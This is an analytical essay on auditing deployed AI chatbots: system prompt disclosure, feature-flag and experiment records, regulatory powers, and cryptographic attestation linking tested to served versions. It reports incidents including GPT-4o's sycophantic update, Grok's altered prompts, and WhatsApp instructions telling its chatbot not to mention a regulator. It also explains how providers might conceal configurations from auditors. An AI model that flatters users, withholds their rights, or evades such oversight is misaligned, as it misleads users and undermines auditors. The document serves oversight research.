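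A poor match does not prove that a prompt is fake. Two copies of GPT-5's system prompt overlapped by only 26.1%, which Lin and colleagues attributed to differences in extraction date and available tools. A rule requiring disclosure of GPT-5's system prompt would therefore need to specify which version.

The study's method makes the 40% figure hard to generalise. Products with well-protected prompts are probably missing. That would make the figure too low if companies guard embarrassing instructions more closely, but too high if careless companies leak more and write worse prompts. The study also counts successive versions of one chatbot as separate products, so its 37 general-purpose chatbots come from a list of only 13 names. The figure therefore describes a collection of prompts built up over more than two years rather than the products on sale today. Among products from early 2025, 67%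 had a problematic instruction, compared with 29% in the last quarter of that year. Lin and colleagues also read the prompts without testing whether the models obeyed them.

They propose that developers confidentially submit system prompts to independent auditors before deployment. Prompts that met published standards could earn a certificate that the public could look up, and developers whose prompts failed would get a detailed report on what to fix. This would keep the text from competitors and attackers, and would give auditors complete documents instead of a collection of leaks. The weakness is that a provider can edit a certified prompt the next day, so the certificate would need to lapse whenever the text changes, or a rule like the component trigger would have to send the new version back to the auditor.

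### What companies have published voluntarily

Anthropic and xAI were the only two of seven leading AI companies publishing the system prompts of their consumer chatbots in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

Anthropic has published the prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, and keeps old versions online. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the page for the Haiku 4.5 model has its original prompt of 15 October 2025 and an update of 18 January 2026. Outsiders can learn a lot by comparing versions. When Anthropic released version 4.7 of Claude in 2026, Willison spotted that its prompt no longer had a passage about the US presidency, which earlier models had needed because they would otherwise deny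 that Trump was president.

The published record is incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that it gives one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other versions, which Anthropic does not publish there, and updates to these prompts do not apply to the API. The page also omits the tool descriptions that the model receives, which can be long. Lin and colleagues had a copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt with about 102,000 characters, while a copy in another collection, with full tool definitions, had 237,000. An auditor who relied on Anthropic's page could easily mistake one configuration for the whole product.

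xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started publishing after an embarrassment. On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the version of its Grok chatbot that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called the change unauthorised and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change, as reported in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, an xAI co-founder blamed that episode on an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

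Less than two months after the promise, xAI had another scandal, described in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI removed an instruction from the prompt and later blamed a line that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That line was missing from xAI's published prompt history, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, so nobody outside the company could have looked it up before the scandal. Staff were updating the public collection by hand, and Willison recommended that xAI automate the updates so that each new prompt was published when it went live. In mid-July xAI adjusted Grok 4's prompts again and announced that it had shared the details publicly on GitHub, according to Willison (2025).

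The instructions for a WhatsApp support chatbot became public by accident. On 8 October 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, found text in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that never appeared on screen. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reports that Redact then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Most were harmless, such as notes on words that people confuse. One covered people who could not delete their account because they had lost their phone or number. It told the chatbot to explain the waiting period for automatic deletion and not to recommend contacting any data protection authority. Another told the chatbot not to cite privacy laws once a user had mentioned a lawyer or a court, even if the user brought those laws up.

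The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users they can complain to a regulator. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told WIRED that the hidden instructions were meant for its support chatbot and that a bug had put them in the help pages. It also said it wanted its support chatbots "not to offer legal advice". That is a fair reason to keep a chatbot from interpreting privacy law, but a poor one for not mentioning a regulator that the company's own policy names.

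By 18 October the hidden text was gone. WhatsApp explained the leak but didn't say whether the chatbot still had the instructions. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the chatbot ever followed them, because Redact had not tested its answers. The instructions were attached to individual help pages, and may have reached the chatbot only when it looked up those pages. A disclosure rule that required companies to publish only their main system prompts could therefore miss 102 blocks like these.

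### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act treats a model separately from the systems built on it. Developers of general-purpose models must keep up-to-date technical documentation, including information on training and testing, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*, the documentation must also explain, where applicable, how the software components fit together. These requirements do not create a register of the prompts and flags in a consumer app.

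The general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, goes further. Signatories with systemic-risk models send the AI Office, but not the public, a report on each model that includes a description of how they intend it to behave. That description includes "providing the system prompt", in the wording quoted by the Future of Life Institute in November 2025. Signatories must update the report if something materially undermines their argument that the risks are acceptable, such as giving the model new tools or building it into products in a very different way. A prompt edit that weakened protection against bioweapons could require an update, but an edit about elections or privacy regulators almost certainly would not. Meta has declined to sign the code, though the Act still binds it.

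The Act's term "substantial modification" mainly concerns high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. It means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's intended purpose. A change to a prompt or flag can meet that definition even if the weights stay the same, because the definition depends on the change's effects. However, a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so most of the changes described so far would not count.

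The exception for planned changes still gives providers a reason to declare their flags early. The provider of a recruitment tool with ten flags could assess all ten in advance and switch between them later without a new assessment.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses enough training compute. The indicative threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model. Abraham and Bucknall object that this test mainly suits fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and misses many other changes. Rewriting a system prompt uses no training compute, so it could never reach the threshold, however much it changed the model's answers.

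US federal procurement guidance mentions system prompts directly, but for a narrower purpose. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing any ideological judgements built into the model, and lists the system prompt among the documents they can use. Under the White House budget office's December 2025 guidance, the minimum disclosure consists of more general documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a model or system card, but agencies can ask for more. The information goes to the agency as a customer, and someone who gets a refusal from a government chatbot gains no right to see the instruction behind it.

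Car regulation has a more exact model. UN Regulation 156, on vehicle software updates, lets a manufacturer give each regulated function an identifier called an RXSWIN ("Rx Software Identification Number"). The *x* stands for the regulation's number, so the identifier for steering, under Regulation 79, is R79SWIN. Each identifier covers all the software relevant to the car's approval under that regulation. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions each identifier covers, with data for checking that nobody has altered them.

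Before an update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects anything the authorities approved, and records the result. If the update requires an extended or new approval, the identifier has to change. An inspector can read the identifier from the car through a standard electronic port and compare it with the register. A new navigation map doesn't change the steering identifier, which keeps minor updates from cluttering the register.

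An AI provider could assign one identifier to the combination of model snapshot, system prompt, classifiers and routing rules that affects answers about a topic such as self-harm, and show it with each response. Showing the identifier only once, in the account settings, would not be enough because a router can change the model between two messages.

Deciding what is relevant is difficult. In a car, engineers can usually separate the steering software from the navigation screen, but one sentence about tone in a language model's system prompt can alter its answers on almost any subject. xAI blamed a line about tone for Grok's antisemitic posts. A provider might, in good faith, judge such a line irrelevant to safety and leave the identifier unchanged. Changing the identifier with every edit to a system prompt would be safer, though it would make the register longer.

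### How a false declaration would come to light

The obvious objection to declarations is that a provider can leave something out or lie. A regulator should not depend on luck to discover undisclosed instructions. xAI's published history was incomplete, and outsiders cannot tell whether that was intentional. The missing line came to light because xAI quoted it, the WhatsApp instructions because of a bug, and the prompts that Lin and colleagues studied largely through leaks.

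Automatic publication would prevent accidental omissions. If the software that puts a prompt into service also writes the register entry, leaving something out takes a deliberate act that colleagues might notice. Penalties could then focus on those acts. US emissions law takes this approach to engine software. It requires carmakers to declare the control strategies that affect emissions and treats an undeclared one as a violation in itself. Courts can also hold individuals responsible. Lin and colleagues cite a case in Shanghai in which two developers went to prison for rewriting a companion app's system prompts to get around its ethical limits.

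A declaration also has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "We regularly adjust our systems to improve safety" is too vague because it is compatible with almost any behaviour. Suppose the provider instead declared, "From 3 March, 10% of adult accounts in France have filter B." If a tester opened 50 independent adult accounts in France and none showed the filter's effects, the chance of that result if the declaration were true would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The tester would not need the 299 accounts required to search for an unknown 1% rollout, because they would know where to look and what to look for.

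Configurations missing from the register are harder to find because testers have no entry to check. Leaks and employees who are free to report omissions help. Some chatbots recite their instructions when asked, which is how Willison obtained Claude's list of tools. A tester can compare the recited instructions with the published text, but a chatbot may invent or garble them, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate rather than proof of an omission.

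Behaviour can provide stronger evidence. Suppose an account refuses a question in ten out of ten fresh chats, but the configuration declared for that account never refuses the same question in a hundred trials. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the account is probably receiving something that the register leaves out. The auditor would have to run the hundred trials, or have the legal power to watch them, because a provider willing to omit a configuration from the register could also fake the trials.

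## The case for inspecting flags and experiment records from the inside

An auditor who suspects that a provider's register leaves something out could find out by inspecting the software that picks each user's version. Engineers need to know which flags are on, who gets them and when they last changed, so they keep records of this for their own use. Supporters of inside inspection want auditors to read those records directly instead of relying on the provider's summary.

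Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, name the kinds of access an auditor might have. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, including its weights and internal activity, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information around the model, such as source code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results. When they wrote, publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access.

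Deployment details matter more than model weights when auditing hidden settings. An expert could study every weight in a model and learn nothing about a flag that relaxes a filter for accounts in Brazil, because the flag is stored elsewhere. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box tester cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the product. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content-moderation service that looks like one component to an outsider, although someone with internal access can see a model, filters, review queues and custom settings.

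Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it has some merit, since source code shows what a product could do but not what it did for a particular user. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system. An auditor can combine the two approaches, using internal records to find out which versions exist and tests to see how each one behaves.

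### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-authored, makes a broader proposal. It uses the term *configuration drift* for the error of treating an audit of one set-up as an audit of the deployed product. It also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit can establish.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they may still miss | Rough cost |
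|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through the API, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internals, with every safeguard removable; incident and decision records; staff across several departments | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
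| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, deployment configurations and hardware, with unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word. At AAL-2 the auditor checks that the audited model matches the deployed one, which rules out some configuration drift. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

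They also want auditors to check each part of a company as often as that part changes. Safety culture might need a deep review once or twice a year, while a new release would trigger its own review. Software would monitor configurations continuously and raise an alert when the product departed from the certified settings. Each certificate would specify the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it was based on, and would no longer be valid if any of them changed materially.

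Auditors can read flag records without waiting for the higher levels. A change history is an ordinary company document that a provider could show to an AAL-2 auditor today. The higher levels mainly add assurance that the history is genuine.

### How a flag system picks a version

Statsig sells software for feature flags and A/B tests, and its manuals are a good guide to how these systems work. According to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), OpenAI was already a customer when it agreed to buy the company, and the software played a central role in how it ships products. OpenAI may have configured its own copy differently from the manuals' defaults.

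A *flag registry* lists every flag with its current state and its *targeting rules*, which determine what each user gets. Datadog's *Targeting rules* gives examples that select users in the US or Canada, users on a premium tier, and accounts more than 90 days old. The software reads the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, the user gets the default.

Statsig puts overrides for named user IDs at the top of the list. Companies use overrides to let their own staff try a feature early. The same mechanism could give a known journalist's account a more cautious chatbot. Outside testers would find this very hard to prove, but an inspector could read the list of overrides in minutes.

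A rule can also apply to a percentage of users. Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* explains that the software combines the user's ID with a *salt*, a piece of text unique to that rule, and puts them through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a large, random-looking number. It then divides that number by 10,000 and uses the remainder as the user's bucket:

bucket = SHA-256(salt, user ID) mod 10,000.

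A 10% rollout might cover buckets 0 to 999. Assignment is effectively random across users, but a given user always lands in the same bucket for the same rule. Because every rule has its own salt, being in one experiment doesn't predict whether a user is in another. If ten independent experiments each change something for 10% of users, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, get the product with no experimental change. If the company makes the ten mutually exclusive, every user gets one of the changes. An auditor who asked to test "the standard version" could end up testing a version that few people use.

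When the product looks up a flag for a user, it can write an entry in the exposure log. Spotify's *What is Exposure Logging?* distinguishes exposure from assignment, because the software may assign someone to a new version when the app opens, and that person may never visit the screen that the new version changes. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes Facebook's system, PlanOut, which logs an exposure when the code requests the setting. The entry includes the experiment's name, the inputs and the values assigned. LaunchDarkly's *Product Updates* (2026) lists a chronological log of each user's experiment exposures, added in July 2026.

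The *change history* records who altered a flag and when. According to Statsig's *Config History*, the company stores its project-wide audit logs indefinitely and lets staff compare two versions of a flag or restore an old one. Flags can also work as *kill switches*. FeatBit's *Feature Flags* explains that turning a flag off gives every user the default "off" version, and nobody has to install new software.

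Some users may still get the old version of a product after a new one launches. In one example from Bakshy and colleagues, Facebook staff ran three experiments on part of the site's design, chose new default settings for everyone, and then started a smaller experiment that put some users back on the original. Companies use this kind of experiment, called a backtest, to check that a decision still looks right months later. Someone who read only the launch announcement would think the old version was gone.

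PlanOut also lets engineers force any setting by adding it to a web address. Even without reading the logs, an auditor with the same tool could use a single account to examine a version that 0.1% of users receive, instead of opening 2,995 accounts to have a good chance of finding it.

### Reconstructing one evening

Suppose a woman in Lyon complains that at 21:40 on 12 March a chatbot encouraged her to stop eating. The current version refuses such requests, and the auditor wants to know which version she used.

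The auditor starts with the woman's user ID and the exact time, then needs her country, plan, account age and other details as they stood that evening. Statsig's software does not store these, so the product has to supply them at every check. If she has since moved from a free plan to a paid one, her current details could match the wrong rule.

The auditor next uses the change history to find the rules in force at 21:40. The page for one flag may not be enough, because Statsig's flag history omits changes to any other flag or user group that the flag refers to. If the rule applies to "new users" and an employee redefined that group on 11 March, the change appears only in the project-wide log.

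The auditor can now run the rules again without relying on the exposure log, because Statsig always returns the same result for the same user details and rules. Say the woman's bucket is 412, and the provider was trying a less sensitive self-harm filter on free accounts in France in buckets 0 to 499. She was in the 5% who got it. An exposure entry for that flag at 21:40 would confirm that the product had looked up the setting for her.

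A missing entry would need explaining, but the explanation could be innocent. By default, Statsig does not record exposures for rules set to 0% or 100%, according to its *Viewing Feature Gate exposures*. A filter that applies to everybody may therefore not appear in the exposure log, although the change history shows when it reached 100%. Statsig also provides functions that let programmers check a flag without logging the exposure. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Statsig merges repeat exposures within an hour for apps and a minute for servers, so the log could confirm that the woman had the weaker filter without showing how many of her messages went through it.

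The auditor can repeat the calculation for every account active that day and count the people who had the weaker filter, broken down by country and plan. The calculation also gives the auditor a list of conversations worth checking for similar answers, which an auditor using only test accounts could not compile.

### Settings that the flag records leave out

An auditor can't tell from a flag marked "on" what the code does next. The wording of the system prompt may be in a different file, and another team may run the router. A setting written directly into the code has no flag. If Facebook's experiment service failed, PlanOut used the value written in the application code, so an outage could put users on a configuration that nobody had chosen for that day.

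Source code can reveal flags that nobody outside the company knew about. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the code contained several undisclosed features behind flags, including a voice interface and Kairos, an agent that would run constantly in the background. It also contained an "undercover mode", which Definable's *Claude Code Source Code Leaked via npm* describes as a way to stop the assistant from revealing internal codenames. Anthropic, quoted by Definable, blamed human error in packaging the release and denied a security breach.

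Anthropic fixed several of those flags to "false" when it compiled the published version, so an auditor who counted every flag in the source code would overestimate what users could receive. The auditor also needs the build settings to tell which flags can still be turned on and which belong to unfinished features.

Old switches can be more dangerous than unfinished ones. Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after it reused an old switch. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not test the function again.

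In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. When trading opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers processed orders correctly, but the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth. That server kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

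The flag had the right value but one server lacked the new code, so a flag record would not have revealed the fault. To know what a flag did on a given day, an auditor also needs to know which version of the software each server was running. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse. Returning to an earlier version without testing it is a risk for AI providers too, and an auditor could reasonably ask when the provider last tested its kill switches.

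Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013). The rule let the SEC punish the missing controls themselves. An inspector at an AI company could find a disused flag attached to an old, permissive system prompt, but would need a comparable rule to require its removal.

### When good access still missed the change

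Academic researchers had unusually wide access to Facebook for a set of experiments around the 2020 US election. Princeton University (2023) reports that they could use user data with no substantive restrictions. Facebook's owner, Meta, could reject study designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings. In one experiment, the researchers moved some users from Facebook's usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Those users saw more untrustworthy content, which made the algorithm look good by comparison.

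Facebook had changed the algorithm during the experiment. Around the start of November 2020, it began introducing 63 emergency "break glass" measures to make untrustworthy election news less visible, according to University College Dublin, where one of the study's critics now works. The critics, Bagchi, Grabowicz and their co-authors, pointed out in 2024 that the original paper had not reported these measures. They applauded Facebook for introducing them, but objected that the comparison group, users on the normal feed, had a temporarily stricter version of it.

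Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that the journal Science published the criticism with an editorial saying the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions. In the study's defence, the researchers assigned users at random, so the comparison holds for the two feeds as Facebook ran them in those months. Facebook had also said publicly in November 2020 that it was taking temporary steps against election misinformation. The mistake was to assume that the result also applied to the algorithm in normal times.

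The researchers had wide access to user data, but the paper's readers did not see the change history. With a dated list of the 63 measures, the researchers could have analysed the weeks before and after them separately, and readers could have judged how far to trust the overall figure. An agreement for inside access should explicitly cover the change history.

A different problem arose with ChatGPT in April 2025, when the records existed but were misleading. OpenAI had prepared an update to GPT-4o, then its main chat model. The update's standard evaluations generally looked good, and an A/B test suggested that the small number of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The updated model turned out to be *sycophantic*, which means it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what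 we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the effects.

An inspector who had seen only the experiment results would probably have approved the launch. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences and usage, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The warning was in the testers' comments. Inspectors therefore need to read those too, and to run their own tests on the experimental version before it reaches everyone. OpenAI has said it will now block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

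An auditor also has to track changes from one day to the next. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Within five days, one user could have had the old model, the new model, the new model with a revised prompt, and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it proactively. A user's complaint about that weekend would be hard to investigate without exposure records that separated the model change from the prompt change.

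### Who can demand the records

Most inside access to AI companies so far has been voluntary, but several public bodies can compel it.

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documentation from providers of general-purpose models, along with any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission could enforce these powers only from August 2026, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice. Both articles cover models, but many flags are part of the app around the model. A provider might argue that exposure logs for a chat app are out of scope, and the Commission would have to show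 why they are relevant to the model's risks.

The EU's Digital Services Act is better suited to inspecting flags, but it covers online platforms and search engines, and its strongest powers apply only to the largest. Those powers cover a chatbot if it is one of these large services or part of one, as Grok is on X. Article 40 requires the largest services to give regulators data and to explain how their algorithms work and how they test them. It also gives approved researchers a way to get data. Article 69 allows the Commission to inspect a company's premises and demand explanations of its IT systems and algorithms. Under Article 72, the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms while it monitors a company, and bring in outside auditors.

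The Commission used powers of this kind in January 2025, when it told X to hand over internal documents on its recommendation system and recent changes to it, and to give officials access to some of its commercial APIs. It also ordered X to preserve documents about future changes to its algorithms for the rest of the year. A similar order could stop an AI provider from deleting its exposure logs during an investigation. Issuing it early would help, because companies may keep detailed logs only briefly.

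The UK's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, demand information from the services it covers, remotely watch a live demonstration of an algorithm, commission an expert's report at the company's expense, and enter premises. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to respond to its requests for information. In March 2025, under an earlier law on video platforms, it fined the company behind OnlyFans about £1 million for inaccurately reporting a setting in its age check. The company had told Ofcom that the check would challenge anyone who looked under 23, but the real setting was 20.

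In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue civil investigative demands, which compel documents and testimony. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the FTC also planned to request information from METR, which had investigated an OpenAI security incident. By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

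The FTC can act against deceptive business practices without a law about AI, by comparing what a company told customers with what its product did. If a provider had advertised a filter on every teenager's account, an exposure log showing that 8% of those accounts never had it would be strong evidence. The FTC's powers are narrower where a company has made no promise, because it would have to show that the practice was unfair. That requires showing that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

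The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and provides for outside auditors without creating a new legal power. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. That is a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. The auditors' access will depend largely on what the companies agree to show them, and they may never see flag histories and exposure logs if the standards do not mention these records.

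### Who pays the auditor and who keeps the records

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on an audit's result, but they accept that this is not enough, because the auditor may still want more work from the company. Other industries have had repeated trouble with companies choosing their own auditors. At AAL-3 and above, they propose that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one the US created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal.

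The small number of leading AI companies makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees usually raises concern. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the accord, each paying the same, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Many of the people with the right expertise also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Regulators can avoid much of the problem by appointing the auditor and billing the company, as Ofcom can for expert reports.

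Companies have legitimate reasons to worry about confidentiality. Flag names can reveal unreleased products, as the Claude Code leak did, and exposure logs show which person received what. Auditors could do much of their work without taking flag names or logs out of the company. Casper and colleagues describe technical arrangements in which the auditor writes an analysis and the company runs it on its own computers. An auditor studying exposure logs could then receive the number of French accounts with a given filter, but no names. For more sensitive material, auditors can work at the company's offices under non-disclosure agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities, which surely hold secrets as sensitive as feature flags. Software for confidential AI audits is less mature. Anthropic and the UK's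 AI Security Institute have tried one system, but only on small models that were not in service.

The hardest objection to answer is that the company under inspection writes the records. Even in the Facebook study, where the academics had the final say over their analysis plans, Meta and the research organisation NORC collected the data, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which companies delayed promised data, never provided it, or shared data with errors that undermined published research. A company that wanted to hide a flag could remove it from the export before an auditor arrived.

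Editing one record convincingly is hard because engineers rely on the same history to find faults, and the flag also leaves traces in the source code, the exposure data, staff messages and the results of experiments. An auditor who can choose at short notice which of these to compare has a fair chance of finding a contradiction. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

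Auditors can also check the company's records against evidence the company does not control. Suppose an auditor has secretly been running 100 ordinary accounts and has kept every answer. If the company falsified the records of a random 5% of accounts, the chance that it falsified at least one of the auditor's is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The auditor would still have to notice the mismatch, as in any outside test, and the company would have to hand over the logs before learning which accounts are the auditor's.

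## The case for proving that the tested version is the served version

A provider's flag records show what users could receive only up to the time an auditor reads them. A register of configurations has the same limit, and both depend on the provider's honesty and record-keeping. Supporters of a chain of custody want each answer a user receives to come with evidence linking it to a version that somebody evaluated. No provider that Abraham and Bucknall scored offers this. Statistical tests on a service's answers can suggest that the provider has swapped the model, but they rarely identify which prompt or filter is running.

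Engineers can link the tested version to the served version with hashes, public logs, secure hardware and mathematical proofs. Each one they add reduces how much the user has to trust the provider.

### A fingerprint of the whole configuration

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly made with SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

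To fingerprint a configuration, the provider hashes each part and then hashes the list of results:

*H* = SHA-256(*h*(weights), *h*(system prompt), *h*(filters), *h*(router), *h*(flags), *h*(code)).

If the prompt includes today's date or the user's name, its hash would change daily or for every user, so the provider hashes the template and the code that fills it in. A hash reveals almost nothing about a prompt of 100,000 characters, but ten on/off flags have only 1,024 possible states, and a competitor could hash them all to see which one matches. The provider can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the settings before hashing them. The result is a *commitment*, which lets the provider reveal the contents to an auditor later but not change them in the meantime.

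Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of the sixteen companies in their sample, Replicate, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents. Replicate, one of the seven hosts they scored, also keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and request the same version months later. The hash would also change if the host replaced the weights with a quantised copy.

Replicate's system shows, as Abraham and Bucknall argue, that a test can be tied to a fixed version, but customers must still trust Replicate that the server runs the files used to compute the version's hash. A hash alone protects users from unannounced changes by an honest host, but a dishonest host could change the files and keep displaying the old hash.

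### A public log of permitted versions

A user who receives a hash needs somewhere to look it up, such as an append-only log. This is a public list where the operator can add entries but cannot alter or remove them without detection. Web browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that identify websites. An entry for a chatbot might hold the hash *H*, the date, and the auditor's signed report on that version.

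The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and repeats this until one *root* hash remains. Altering any old entry changes the root. To show that *H* is in the log, the operator sends only the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the root, about 20 for a log of a million entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's. Independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive, because an operator could otherwise keep one log for auditors and another for users.

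### Measurement by the server's own chip

In *attestation*, a server's hardware provides evidence of what the server is running. Some processors can run software in a sealed area, called an *enclave* or trusted execution environment, whose memory the server's owner cannot read or alter. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. The chip maker vouches for the key.

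The user's app sends a fresh random number so that the server cannot replay an old reply. The app then checks the signature on the reply and looks for the measurement in the log. If both checks pass, the app encrypts the question so that only that enclave can read it. Without the encryption, the provider could pass the checks with one server and send the question to another.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to cover the audit as well as the product. The model's developer and the auditor each check that an enclave is genuine, then the developer uploads the encrypted weights and the auditor uploads the encrypted test questions. Neither sees what the other uploads. The enclave hashes both, runs the tests and publishes a signed statement that ties the two hashes to the score. When someone later uses the model, a second enclave fetches that statement,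 hashes the weights it has received, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement. Every reply comes with a signed record of the model, the prompt, the response and the audit result, which a user could take to a regulator.

Their prototype ran a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. It produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an ordinary GPU running the model at higher precision. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost on the GPU. The same processors cost $2.61 without the enclave, so most of that 48-fold difference comes from the lack of a GPU.

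GPUs with a secure mode do far better. Cai and colleagues served a similar model from one Nvidia H100 and found that the secure mode reduced output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. The lower figure is more relevant to busy services, which handle many requests at once. Large models are harder to protect because they need many GPUs working together, and Schnabl and colleagues said in 2025 that the H100's secure mode did not support this.

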